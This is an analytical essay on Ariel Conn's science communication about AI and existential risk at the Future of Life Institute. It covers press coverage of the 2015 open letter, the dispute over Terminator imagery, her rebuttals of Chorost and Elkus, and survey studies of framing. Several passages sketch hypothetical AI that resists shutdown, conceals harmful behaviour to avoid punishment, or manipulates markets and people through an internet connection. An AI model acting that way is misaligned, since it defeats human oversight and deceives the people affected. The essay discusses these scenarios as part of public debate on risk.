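# Ariel Conn on communicating existential risk and AI to the public

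## Ariel Conn's work at the Future of Life Institute and the press coverage she faced

Ariel Conn is a science writer and policy consultant who ran media and outreach for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from 2015 to 2019. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The dangers of AI became a regular news subject during her time there, and much of her job was explaining them to people who knew them mainly from films. She never set out in one place how she thought this should be done. Her views are spread across signed articles, podcast episodes and one reply to a critic that she wrote with three colleagues.

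In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile *Ariel Conn*, Conn recalled earning a degree in English, working in advertising and marketing for a few years, and then returning to university for physics and geophysics. She studied earthquakes for a couple of years before she turned to science communication and found FLI. GESDA's *Ariel Conn* lists NASA, the Idaho National Laboratory, an advertising agency and astrology.com among her past employers and clients. At the end of 2016, she introduced herself on the FLI podcast as the institute's Director of Media and Communications. Her title later expanded to include weapons policy. According to Doha Debates' *Ariel Conn*, she followed the debate in the US Department of Defense and at the United Nations over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

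After FLI, she ran Mag10 Media, which FLI's later biography *Ariel Conn* describes as an organisation for improving science communication. She also helped found Global Shield, a nonprofit that works with governments on catastrophic risk. HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert* lists her as leading a research group on AI in defence systems for the standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' association.

FLI was small and new when she arrived. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, as the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* records, and volunteers did most of the early work. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the year's spending at $2.9 million, most of which went to research grants. Outreach took 3 per cent, or under $90,000, and most of that paid for the institute's news site.

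### The terms she had to explain

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Conn's explainer *Existential Risk* (2015) defined it more plainly as "any risk that has the potential to eliminate all of humanity", or at least to kill so many people that the survivors could not rebuild society to its present standard of living. Her definition requires mass death, while the wider one would also cover a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if few people died in setting it up. The narrower wording is probably better for a first explanation to general readers, since they can see why it matters without any background in philosophy.

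The rest of the explainer briefly covers asteroids and supervolcanoes, then nuclear war, biotechnology, AI and climate change. It gives AI and biotechnology two sentences each, with a benefit and a danger for both. Conn thought climate change was unlikely to be an existential risk by itself, but that it could make war or pandemics more likely. She then listed some false alarms: early fears that the human body could not withstand train speeds above 30 miles an hour, that telephones would give electric shocks, and that the Y2K computer bug would bring disaster. Organisations that warn of catastrophe rarely remind readers how often such warnings have been wrong. Y2K fits the list poorly, though, because programmers spent years fixing the bug before the deadline, and many of them would say the warning worked.

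Three more terms recur in Conn's work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. The AI that the public knew in 2015 was narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. In *From The New Yorker* (2015), her summary of a magazine profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Conn added that such a system could improve its own intelligence. She wrote that many experts thought it was at least a couple of decades away, if it came at all.

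An AI system has misaligned goals when its goals differ from what people want, whether or not it has feelings or ill will. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives the example of a system told to reduce congestion in San Francisco at all costs. The system might begin by timing the traffic lights better, but it might also close every bridge into the city from five to ten in the morning. Closing the bridges would reduce congestion as instructed, but the instruction was faulty because it didn't account for people's need to use the roads.

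### The open letter and its headlines

AI had been improving faster than many researchers expected, particularly at recognising images and speech, and large technology firms were investing heavily. Famous people were also expressing concern publicly. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race". FLI held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with 79 participants according to its annual report. The institute admitted no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly, as it explained in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The programme covered the economic effects of AI, the prospects for human-level AI, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors.

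The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed on 11 January, the date of Jesse Galef's notice *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The letter now carries a date in October, probably left over from a relaunch of the site that autumn. Its tone is mild. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, held out the hope of ending disease and poverty, and briefly mentioned "potential pitfalls". The words "robot", "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the body of the letter. The signatories included many of the people who were building the technology, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of DeepMind.

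Reporters changed the open letter's message. At the technology site CNET, Nick Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though Statt put it decades away. The headline of BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* was nearly the opposite of the truth, since the signatories had asked for research to expand. The article itself was better, reporting the hopes about disease and poverty and the concern about jobs, but it ended with Hawking's December remarks, which were not part of the letter. IFLScience ran a picture caption about acting now to prevent "the creation of terminators". Even a sober agency story, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), came with a photograph of a humanoid robot. None of these outlets reported that robots were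 about to attack, but readers could easily get that impression from the pictures and from phrases like "protect mankind".

The journalist Erik Sofge complained about this coverage within days, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By his account, a hurried reporter reads the letter online, interviews nobody who worked on it, and adds old remarks by Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk for context, though neither is an AI researcher. An editor then adds a frightening headline. Sofge noted that neither the CNET nor the BBC story quoted any of the researchers behind the letter. When he called researchers himself, Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told him that its purpose was partly to calm the press and to draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage lender's software that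 breaks privacy law by accident. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence.

Sofge is convincing about how journalists covered the letter but much less so about their motives. He accused them of lying on the evidence of a handful of bad headlines. He also made FLI sound less interested in superintelligence than it was. A research document published with the letter had a section on the subject, as he acknowledged, and superintelligence was one of the four themes in San Juan. According to FLI's own FAQ, most of the AI researchers there thought it more than 50 per cent likely that machines would reach human level in all cognitive tasks this century. Musk then announced a $10 million gift to FLI for safety research and spoke of scenarios from which civilisation does not recover. Sofge added an update admitting that he had underplayed the institute's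 interest in acting on the question. The reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they had not invented the concern behind it. FLI's decision to meet in private, however good for candour, had left them with only a dry document and old Musk quotations to work from.

Conn's part in these January events is unclear. FLI does not list her among the conference's organisers or the people in its group photograph. The explainer and the Bostrom piece both date from November, so she seems to have taken on a problem that already existed.

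### How the institute and Conn responded

FLI's attitude to the coverage was mixed. In its October 2015 FAQ, the institute complained that most media outlets reduced the issue to "Terminator-like scenarios" and that alarmist framing helped nobody. Yet Galef had listed the BBC and CNET as sample coverage, and both appear again in Conn's year-end newsletter *2015*, below a sentence saying how honoured the institute felt to have received so much press. The annual report gives a figure of more than 1,000 articles. Press offices keep track of coverage whether or not they like it, so the list is poor evidence of what Conn thought of the BBC's headline. Still, FLI was gaining attention from stories whose framing it disliked, and it faced the same difficulty again with its 2017 film "Slaughterbots".

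FLI responded by relaunching its website in October 2015 as a news site covering AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Conn wrote in the newsletter that the aim was to draw attention to both the risks and the opportunities of technology. Open Philanthropy, which gave FLI $100,000 for general support in 2016, agreed that media discussion of AI risk was "often unclear and poorly informed". It thought a news operation with well-known advisers on call might help, and estimated that the two-person communications staff cost about $150,000 a year. But it did not think the material FLI had published so far was very likely to improve press coverage, though it said this impression might be wrong because the work was so new. FLI staff reviewed that judgement before Open Philanthropy published it online.

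Conn's idea of the remedy comes through in the profile, where the interviewer asked what advice she had for women entering the field. She told them to learn communication skills, because all scientific fields need more people who can tell a story in words or pictures. She thought anyone who could produce "an accurate and engaging narrative around a scientific topic" would find work more easily. This was only career advice, but "accurate" and "engaging" do describe what was missing in January 2015, when the letter was accurate but, in Sofge's word, "bloodless", and CNET's supercomputer was engaging but inaccurate.

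Conn made a fuller argument the following spring in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (2016), a rebuttal of two articles in the online magazine Slate. The Future of Life Institute later listed it among the year's most popular pieces. One of her targets, the writer Adam Elkus, had criticised the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell for treating human values as a purely technical problem and neglecting the question of whose values a machine should follow. Conn objected that Elkus had relied on snippets of a single interview. She cited a talk at CERN that January in which Russell had named differences between individuals and cultures as one of the obvious difficulties.

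Conn argued that an article that makes a leading safety researcher look incompetent adds to public fear of AI, and that people who come to dislike a field are less willing to fund it. In her view, a later correction does not fully repair the damage, because readers already have doubts. Slate did publish an interview with Russell two days after Elkus's piece. Conn thought the interview was reasonable, but she called such second chances uncommon.

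Her complaint about the reporting is well supported, but her claim about funding is not, at least in that article, where she gave no example of a project that lost money because of bad press. FLI's own experience suggests the opposite, if anything, since it received Musk's $10 million and about 300 grant applications in 2015, the year of the "protect mankind" headlines. The field might have done even better with better coverage, but there is no way to know. Conn also had an interest that she did not mention in the article, since Russell sat on FLI's advisory board and the annual report lists a recommended grant to him of $342,727. That does not make her wrong about what he had said at CERN, which anyone can check, but readers of an article about journalistic standards might have wanted to know it.

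### Which words are hers

The Slate rebuttal is the best kind of evidence for Conn's opinions, because she signed it and argued a case in it. A byline alone is weaker evidence, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) archive under her name also contains event notices, guest posts and interviews with other people, and she may have done little more than post some of these online. The Bostrom piece is partly a summary, so its definition of superintelligence is in her words but the reasoning about near-infinite stakes is Bostrom's. The copy of the explainer, *Existential Risk*, on FLI's site has no byline. An outside bibliography credits it to Conn and dates it 16 November 2015, and colleagues may have edited the text since.

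Podcasts need more care, because a good host will raise objections she doesn't share and ask for explanations she could give herself. If Conn asks whether a danger is exaggerated, she may think so, or she may expect her listeners to think so. Her questions are fair evidence of what she thought the audience needed to hear about, and the answers are the guests' views. Her introductions show what she was willing to say in public, though not always on her own behalf. When she opened an episode on hopeful futures at the end of 2018 by explaining why "we at FLI" spend so much time on existential risks, she was speaking for her employer.

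*Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's best-known introduction to the subject, is unsigned. It opens with a quotation from Tegmark, FLI's president, and later uses "I" in a passage sympathising with robotics pioneers over their treatment by the tabloids. The voice is Tegmark's, and nothing marks it as Conn's. Several of its arguments resemble hers, but she might have learned them from him, or both might have been repeating what everyone in the office said. The article is evidence of the message FLI wanted to spread while she ran its outreach, but only something she signed would show that she agreed with it.

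Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, criticized "Slaughterbots", FLI's film about autonomous weapons. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018), he named Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark as the people who had replied to him. Conn signed the whole reply, so it is fair to hold her to its claims, though nobody outside the group can tell which sentences she wrote.

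## Why she rejected the picture of the evil robot

The Future of Life Institute made its fullest case against the evil robot in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an unsigned introduction written in Tegmark's voice. Its example is the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind" and the picture that usually accompanies such headlines, a sinister robot carrying a weapon. The institute found three separate mistakes in these stories, which suggest that AI would have to become conscious, turn evil and have a robot's body before it could threaten anyone.

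An AI doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. A pedestrian struck by a driverless car suffers the same injuries whether or not the car has experiences. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to its target, which answers the objection that a machine without experiences can't have goals. Malice is unnecessary too. A superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its goals, and it could do enormous damage if those goals were misaligned. FLI thought such a system wouldn't need a body either, only an internet connection, because it could make money on the financial markets and pay people to do physical work without their knowing what it was for.

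The argument about bodies rests on a large assumption, that the system can already outwit markets and manipulate people. It also fits awkwardly with the rest of the introduction, which lists autonomous weapons as one of the two dangers that experts consider most likely. A picture of an armed machine is fairly accurate for those weapons, though any malice would be that of the person who sent the machine.

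Hawking had made the point about malice in much the same words when he answered questions on Reddit in October 2015. Tegmark (2015) reposted the answers for FLI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher whose classes always ended up having "The Terminator Conversation" would tell students that the media exaggerated the danger, and that the real problem was complex software behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. The teacher asked Hawking whether it was naive to dismiss the "evil AI" of the films. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people had said, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants will drown, and he wanted humanity to avoid being in their position.

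The anthill appears in FLI's introduction in nearly identical sentences. This is no surprise, since Hawking sat on the institute's scientific advisory board, but it means the two texts are one argument rather than two independent opinions. That argument explains how a machine might harm people through indifference, but not why it would resist when they tried to stop it. Hawking addressed that in a different answer, using the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's idea that an extremely intelligent system would probably come to seek survival and resources whatever its goal, because both would help it reach that goal.

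Conn reasoned similarly about motives, but no statement by her about Terminator pictures has been found, so the complaint about pictures has to be credited to FLI. Her colleagues kept making it after she left. In Nick Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, an article for Scientific American, FLI's Emilia Javorsky recalled that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She said that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems have no malevolence. Hilden was writing about researchers who hope better fiction could displace the Terminator. One of them, Nina Beguš of Berkeley, has proposed a discipline called the "artificial humanities", which would use stories and philosophy to explore what AI could do for people.

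Javorsky was probably exaggerating about "every article", and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025), a study of 818 images from six German print publications, found that pictures of people outnumbered pictures of robots. But those images came from 2019, 2022 and 2023, well after the coverage that annoyed FLI.

Killer robots also appeared on FLI's own site. A short story by the physicist Wilczek in *Reality Bytes*, posted there under Conn's name in 2015, has an illustration whose file is called "killer_robot". The file name is weak evidence, and it doesn't show who chose the picture. The story begins by dismissing the fear of malignant superintelligence, then describes a military AI that falls in love with a civilian one, is rejected, and starts a nuclear war in a rage. Wilczek was joking, and the history turns out to be a trailer for a virtual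 reality game, but the plot is a clear case of anthropomorphism, which means crediting a machine with human feelings, motives or ways of thinking.

### Whether a machine needs feelings

Conn argued against anthropomorphism in the first half of her April 2016 rebuttal to the writer Michael Chorost. In *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (Slate, 2016), Chorost argued that an AI system without feelings cannot want anything, and so will never act against human interests or fight human resistance. A system that did acquire feelings could be rewarded and punished, he argued, and it would develop a moral sense because it would have to get along in a world run by humans, who would punish it for behaving badly. By the time it was able to cover the Earth with solar panels, one of Bostrom's examples, it would know that doing so was wrong. Chorost thought such feelings could arise only through something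 like evolution, in an environment harsh enough to kill off the failures.

Conn replied that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything about it. Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without wanting anyone to spell properly. AlphaGo, the Google program that had recently beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, did not want to beat him. Her third example was a robot that follows a path to a destination and is instructed to put reaching the destination ahead of keeping to the path. When it meets an obstacle, it finds another route without any emotional attachment to the destination.

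The robot is the best of these examples because, unlike a spelling checker, it meets resistance and changes its plan to get past the obstacle, which is just what Chorost thought required desire. Conn didn't go on to ask what happens if the obstacle is a person reaching for the off switch, but the question follows from the example, and Hawking's answer about survival applies to it.

Chorost had also used AlphaGo as an example, and he and Conn agreed that it felt nothing. He took this as a sign that such programs are harmless, while she thought feelings were beside the point. He was right that AlphaGo was harmless, since it only played Go. But he also needed a reason to think that a much more capable system acting in the world would be just as harmless without feelings, and for that he relied mostly on the word "want".

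He also assumed that a system with wants would have to develop much as animals did. Conn answered that planes have none of a bird's biochemistry and still fly higher, faster and farther. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine must copy biology to match its abilities. It doesn't prove that intelligence is like flight in this respect, but Conn only needed to show that nobody should simply assume AI will resemble humans.

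Her reply about punishment is stronger. Children soon learn that one way to stay out of trouble is not to get caught, and Conn saw no reason why a superintelligent system couldn't learn the same thing. People can only punish the harm they notice, so punishment may reward concealment as much as good behaviour. She added that punishment "might just antagonize" the system, which is odd in an article against anthropomorphism, since only something with feelings can be antagonized. Her point about concealment doesn't depend on that claim, and neither does her question about the moral progress Chorost expected: even if machines became gentler over time, as he believed humans had, how would people survive the violent early stages?

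Conn wrote that what an AI wants depends on "what it is programmed to do". This is true of a spelling checker, whose rules somebody wrote, but only partly true of AlphaGo. Chorost had described how engineers fed millions of human games to a neural network until it modelled the way experts play. The engineers chose the goal and the training method, but they didn't write the moves. Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, also learn their behaviour, and according to an explainer that Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave their readers in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, nobody fully understands how the models work. A system that learns may learn something its makers never intended, and then reading its instructions won't be enough to predict what it does. Conn's wording is therefore out of date, but this supports her conclusion that nobody could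 yet guarantee how advanced AI would behave and that researchers should start work early.

She was a little careless with Chorost, too. She credited him with the argument that a superintelligence would need time and resources to invent weapons of mass destruction, but he had attributed it to the novelist Ramez Naam and then moved on to a different argument. She also described him as wanting AI to evolve without interference from safety researchers, whom he never mentioned. Neither mistake affects the dispute about feelings, but she should have avoided them in an article where she complains about other people's inaccuracy.

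### Adam Elkus and the cost of bad press

Conn had more to complain about with Adam Elkus, her other target, but she was also less fair to him. Elkus accused Russell of trying to avoid social questions through engineering. Yet in remarks included in Slate's *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell allowed for values "that we disagree on among ourselves" and suggested that machines should lean towards doing nothing where values conflict. Elkus had these remarks in front of him, which makes Conn's charge that he invented a position for Russell easier to believe.

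Elkus asked what gave scientists like Russell the right to determine how a machine develops its values, and whether everyone should have a say. Conn wrote that Elkus thought Russell had no right to work on the problem because he was a "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientist". But someone could welcome Russell's research and still ask Elkus's question. Conn called the remark ad hominem and said she would treat it as a call for more disciplines and viewpoints, which Russell already supported. Her response addressed who gets consulted, but not Elkus's question about who decides.

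Conn also didn't address Elkus's best argument, which he took from the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins held that every community has tacit knowledge that is difficult or impossible to represent in a computer. On this view, a care robot can behave acceptably towards elderly people in Japan only because its programmers understand Japanese society. Elkus had this argument in mind when he told Russell to brush up on his AI history. Conn replied that Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook and had already absorbed the lessons of past failures, but she didn't say which lessons or how. She had a better answer to Elkus's jibe that a machine might learn about race relations from the racist silent film *The Birth of a Nation*. She suggested that a machine could study all films, together with their reviews and the way public reactions changed over the years, though somebody would still have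 to decide how much weight to give the reviewers of 1915.

Another reply to Elkus on the same website shows what she might have conceded. In *Too smart for our own good?*, which the Future of Life Institute reposted from his blog, Matt Scherer was just as annoyed by the "out-of-context snippets" and straw men, but he thought Elkus had "inadvertently" made some good points. Many religious people and firm individualists reject the idea that morality means maximising total benefit, and Scherer observed that such people are largely absent from AI safety conferences. Russell later took up the objection. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from his 2019 book in which he repeats a critic's question, in wording that matches Elkus's, and denies that he wants to install a single value system of his own design.

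Judging by her use of Russell's recorded talks, I think Conn was mostly defending accuracy rather than protecting her field from criticism, but her argument changes when she turns to fear and funding. The misquotation was reason enough to object to Elkus's article, but she also judged it "from the perspective of beneficial AI research" and found that it did more harm than good. An accurate article about a real failing in the field could fail the same test by frightening readers and putting off donors.

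By November 2017 she seemed less worried about public opinion. In *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode she hosted, Maynard described technologists who kept quiet about the risks of AI because they feared the public would restrict their research. Conn said she was "not convinced" that telling people about risks would stop researchers from doing their work. The two positions are compatible, since false stories might damage a field even if honest warnings do not, but she never explained the difference.

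### Who was to blame for the headlines

Later in the same episode, after both guests had mentioned Elon Musk, Conn said that the media picked up many of his remarks and people took them for fear-mongering. When she looked up the remarks in full and in context, she said, they usually seemed more reasonable. She gave no example, and Musk did warn in January 2015 that civilisation might not recover. She disclosed that Musk supported FLI, but had made no similar disclosure when she defended Russell.

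Neither guest took up her complaint. Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, called the media a "convenient target". He was more concerned about the culture around Musk, which he thought was too quick to believe in simple technological solutions, and he wanted people to scrutinise such claims as they would a politician's. Maynard, who directs the Risk Innovation Lab at Arizona State University, said he often worked with journalists and that the few times they had misquoted him, it was usually his own fault. He thought experts should learn to communicate better and get less upset, because a bad story rarely has as much influence as they imagine. Conn did not reply, and ended the discussion soon afterwards because Stilgoe had to leave.

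Maynard was speaking from his own experience, and headline writers are much less interested in a professor of risk than in Musk or Hawking. Still, his advice applies to FLI's conduct in January 2015, when the institute kept reporters out of its conference and then disliked their coverage.

### The case for the Terminator

Some people who share FLI's concern think that it should stop apologising for the film. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, argued that *The Terminator* and the serious worry share two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet, the military network that starts the war, attacks because it sees all people as a threat, not because it hates humanity, as the usual objection claims. In the sequel, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back.

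The films contain one of the three mistakes FLI identifies, since Skynet becomes "self-aware" just before the attack. They avoid the mistake about malice and partly avoid the one about bodies, because Skynet is a computer network that kills most of its victims with nuclear missiles. FLI's own introduction describes a scenario surprisingly close to the plot, in which a superintelligent system on a geoengineering project damages the ecosystem and treats human attempts to stop it as "a threat to be met". The reading list also recommends an e-book with a Terminator scenario "more plausible than the movie version".

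According to skluug, disowning the film because people find it silly is "fundamentally dishonest", even if nobody means to deceive, and also bad tactics. An advocate who denies that AI risk is like *The Terminator* and then describes machines wiping out humanity will leave listeners confused or suspicious. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, because far more people will watch an action film than read Bostrom. He admitted that most viewers remember Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun rather than Skynet's reasoning, and he wasn't sure how much public awareness mattered. Drezner added in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that AGI has few historical precedents, so people naturally turn to fiction.

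This is a good argument against telling people the film is irrelevant to the subject. It is a weaker defence of the pictures, because a photograph of a metal skeleton with a gun shows the part of the story that Yglesias wanted people to set aside. An explainer could accept the comparison with Skynet and still ask the picture editor for a different image.

### What the pictures do to readers

In the most direct test of robot pictures, the effect was smaller than FLI might have expected. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a superhero film. Others saw friendly household robots, the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, or no picture. The researchers also varied whether the text mentioned AI's benefits, its dangers (including "the end of humanity"),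 both or neither. The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI.

Combinations of picture and text did matter, though not much. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for developing and funding AI was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the text about dangers, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the text about benefits. The first combination resembles the press coverage of January 2015. But Bingaman and colleagues measured support, whereas FLI complained that the pictures gave people the wrong idea of the danger. A reader could support AI research as much as before and still believe that the risk was an uprising of angry robots.

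Words seem to have similarly small effects. In Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, and neither did asking people about science fiction films beforehand, except among those who had seen many. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference, and she concluded that people feared the weapons themselves rather than the name.

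The 2026 experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closest to Conn's worry about anthropomorphism. They gave 718 Americans several pages about language models or recommendation systems, in versions with and without human-like wording, and asked for their views of AI before and after. The wording had little or no immediate effect on beliefs about responsibility, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers and came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. As the researchers acknowledged, one reading session can't show what years of Terminator pictures might do. But for a single article, the result suggests Conn was right to spend more effort on what Chorost and Elkus had argued than FLI spent on the robots in the illustrations.

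## Presenting benefits with risks and giving the public a say

Conn usually aimed for some kind of balance in her articles about AI. That can mean presenting benefits alongside harms, quoting experts who disagree, or covering both present and distant dangers, and a writer can do one of these well while neglecting the others. Conn was good at reporting disagreement, but she had the most trouble choosing between present and distant dangers.

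### Hope as a reason to work on risk

At the end of 2018, Conn devoted a whole episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), to what might go right. She interviewed six guests instead of the usual two. Existential hope is the idea that humanity could reach a far better future if it avoids catastrophe. One guest, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, credited the phrase to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who had been trying to define existential risk in terms of expected value, which is roughly how good the future will be on average across all the ways it could go. An existential catastrophe destroys much of that value. Their paper *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) gave the name "existential hope" to the opposite case, the chance of something extremely good happening.

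Conn told listeners that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was confident that a future "greater than any of us can imagine" was possible if humanity overcame these risks. She said the institute's work on them did not come from expecting the world to end tragically. Later in the episode, speaking for herself rather than the institute, she said that people's hopes are the reason to prevent existential risks. This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks FLI opposes technology. She may also have needed the reminder herself, as she called the work "a bit of an emotional drain" in her FLI profile, and she said the six interviews had done her a great deal of good.

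Tegmark, another guest, also thought hope was more useful than fear. He said that students who ask him for career advice tell him what they want to do, not that they might get murdered or develop cancer. Yet humanity as a whole goes to see *The Terminator*. He argued that people cooperate better when they share a positive vision, citing the unification of Germany and Italy. Those are poor examples, since both countries unified largely through war. The point about careers is better, though a student can picture a job far more easily than anyone can picture a good future with superintelligence.

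Some of the hopes in the episode were at least as speculative as the dangers. Josh Clark, who had just made a podcast series about the end of the world, suggested that people might one day grow new universes in laboratories and move into them. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute imagined that within one or two decades, home machines could make antibodies against a new disease overnight, although he didn't think anyone was building one. Hearing about laboratory-grown universes probably won't make superintelligence seem more plausible to a listener who already finds it far-fetched.

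Conn was more cautious than her guests. She was "a little bit skeptical" that technology alone could solve today's problems, and she worried that companies were too concerned with profit and that too few people understood what was happening. When Aguirre listed things people want and later regret, such as addictive drugs and sugary food, she added social media. She pointed out that access to technology is unequal around the world. She asked Sandberg why programmers don't make software as reliable as aeroplanes, and he answered that customers are mostly unwilling to pay for it.

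These questions improved on the usual list of benefits and harms, which can be balanced and still leave out who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. Stilgoe had raised this a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute episode with Maynard. He said that technologies tend to help the powerful most, even when they work as intended. Conn replied that she would count growing inequality as a risk. Stilgoe didn't think the word "risk" quite covered it, because talk of risk directs attention to technology going wrong.

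In the Future of Life Institute's *Mission AI* (2018), Conn said she hesitated to ask about the ethics of children using AI because she liked the idea of staying hopeful, but she asked anyway. Randi Williams, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab who studied children and smart toys, replied that of course there were ethical issues, including privacy.

### Experts who disagree

*The AI Wars* (2015) is Conn's best piece of balanced reporting, but its title is unbalanced. She began by deploring "media fear mongering" about malevolent machines, then announced that a battle of the AI war had already started, by which she meant an argument between researchers at a conference that December. The joke is clear by the second sentence, but people who saw only the headline got the impression of a war, and FLI had complained all year about misleading headlines.

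The article itself is fair. Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. Yann LeCun of Facebook said he didn't know what "human-level intelligence" meant. He thought machines would lack the drives that make people harm one another, and he saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into them. Conn did not challenge this, though Hawking had argued two months earlier that a drive to survive would probably arise anyway.

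On the other side, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He wanted researchers to start early because society might need good answers before it had time to work them out. Gary Marcus of New York University said that better AI, not just AGI, needed preparation because security problems had already appeared. Conn also reported that Ng said he was glad other people were studying the ethics of AI, even if he didn't want to spend his own time on it.

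She gave almost as much space to jobs, the one danger that nearly every speaker took seriously. Ng argued most strongly for doing something about unemployment. LeCun answered that the world had recovered from the job losses caused by the steam engine, but Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought technology was now changing too fast for that comparison to hold. Bostrom was unexpectedly cheerful, and said that aristocrats, children and retired people had always enjoyed life without working.

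Conn was less neutral when she described the debate in her own words. She called the researchers who had not joined the safety camp "stragglers", which implies that they would catch up. She concluded that people disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, not whether to do it. But someone who would put the work off because it resembles planning for Alpha Centauri disagrees substantially with someone who wants to begin now. Ng and LeCun also thought that another "AI winter", a long stall in research, was likely. No such winter has come, so Conn was right not to treat their doubts as a reason to wait. But by emphasizing agreement, she made the dispute look smaller than it was.

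### Present harms and distant ones

Conn herself raised the dispute over priorities in the 2017 episode with Maynard and Stilgoe, asking how anyone should deal with the risks of superintelligence when many researchers thought it was impossible or hundreds of years away. Maynard, who called himself something of a cynic about such forecasts, worried that people who concentrate on speculative dangers will miss smaller, closer catastrophes. He saw no sense in spending "millions upon millions of dollars" on a hypothetical threat at the expense of problems such as algorithmic bias, where software treats some groups unfairly.

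Stilgoe agreed. He suggested this was because superintelligence is an interesting engineering problem, and because scientists who gather to assess a risk tend to describe it in ways that call for scientific solutions. He noticed that the proposed answer was usually more AI, delivered by engineers, rather than less AI or a decision by politicians.

Conn did not reply to these criticisms, but thanked Maynard for a different remark, about researchers who kept risks to themselves. A host doesn't have to argue with her guests, but FLI paid for the kind of research they were criticising. In the 2018 hope episode, Tegmark said one of the year's successes was $2 million from Musk for ten groups working on AGI safety. Conn could have used Marcus's argument that nearer systems need some of the same preparation. She could also have pointed out that FLI was campaigning on autonomous weapons, since both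 guests had mentioned work on that issue as a sign that people were acting on nearer dangers too.

The same complaint returned when chatbots became popular. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, while a control group read none.

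The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout. The only hint that they distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it.

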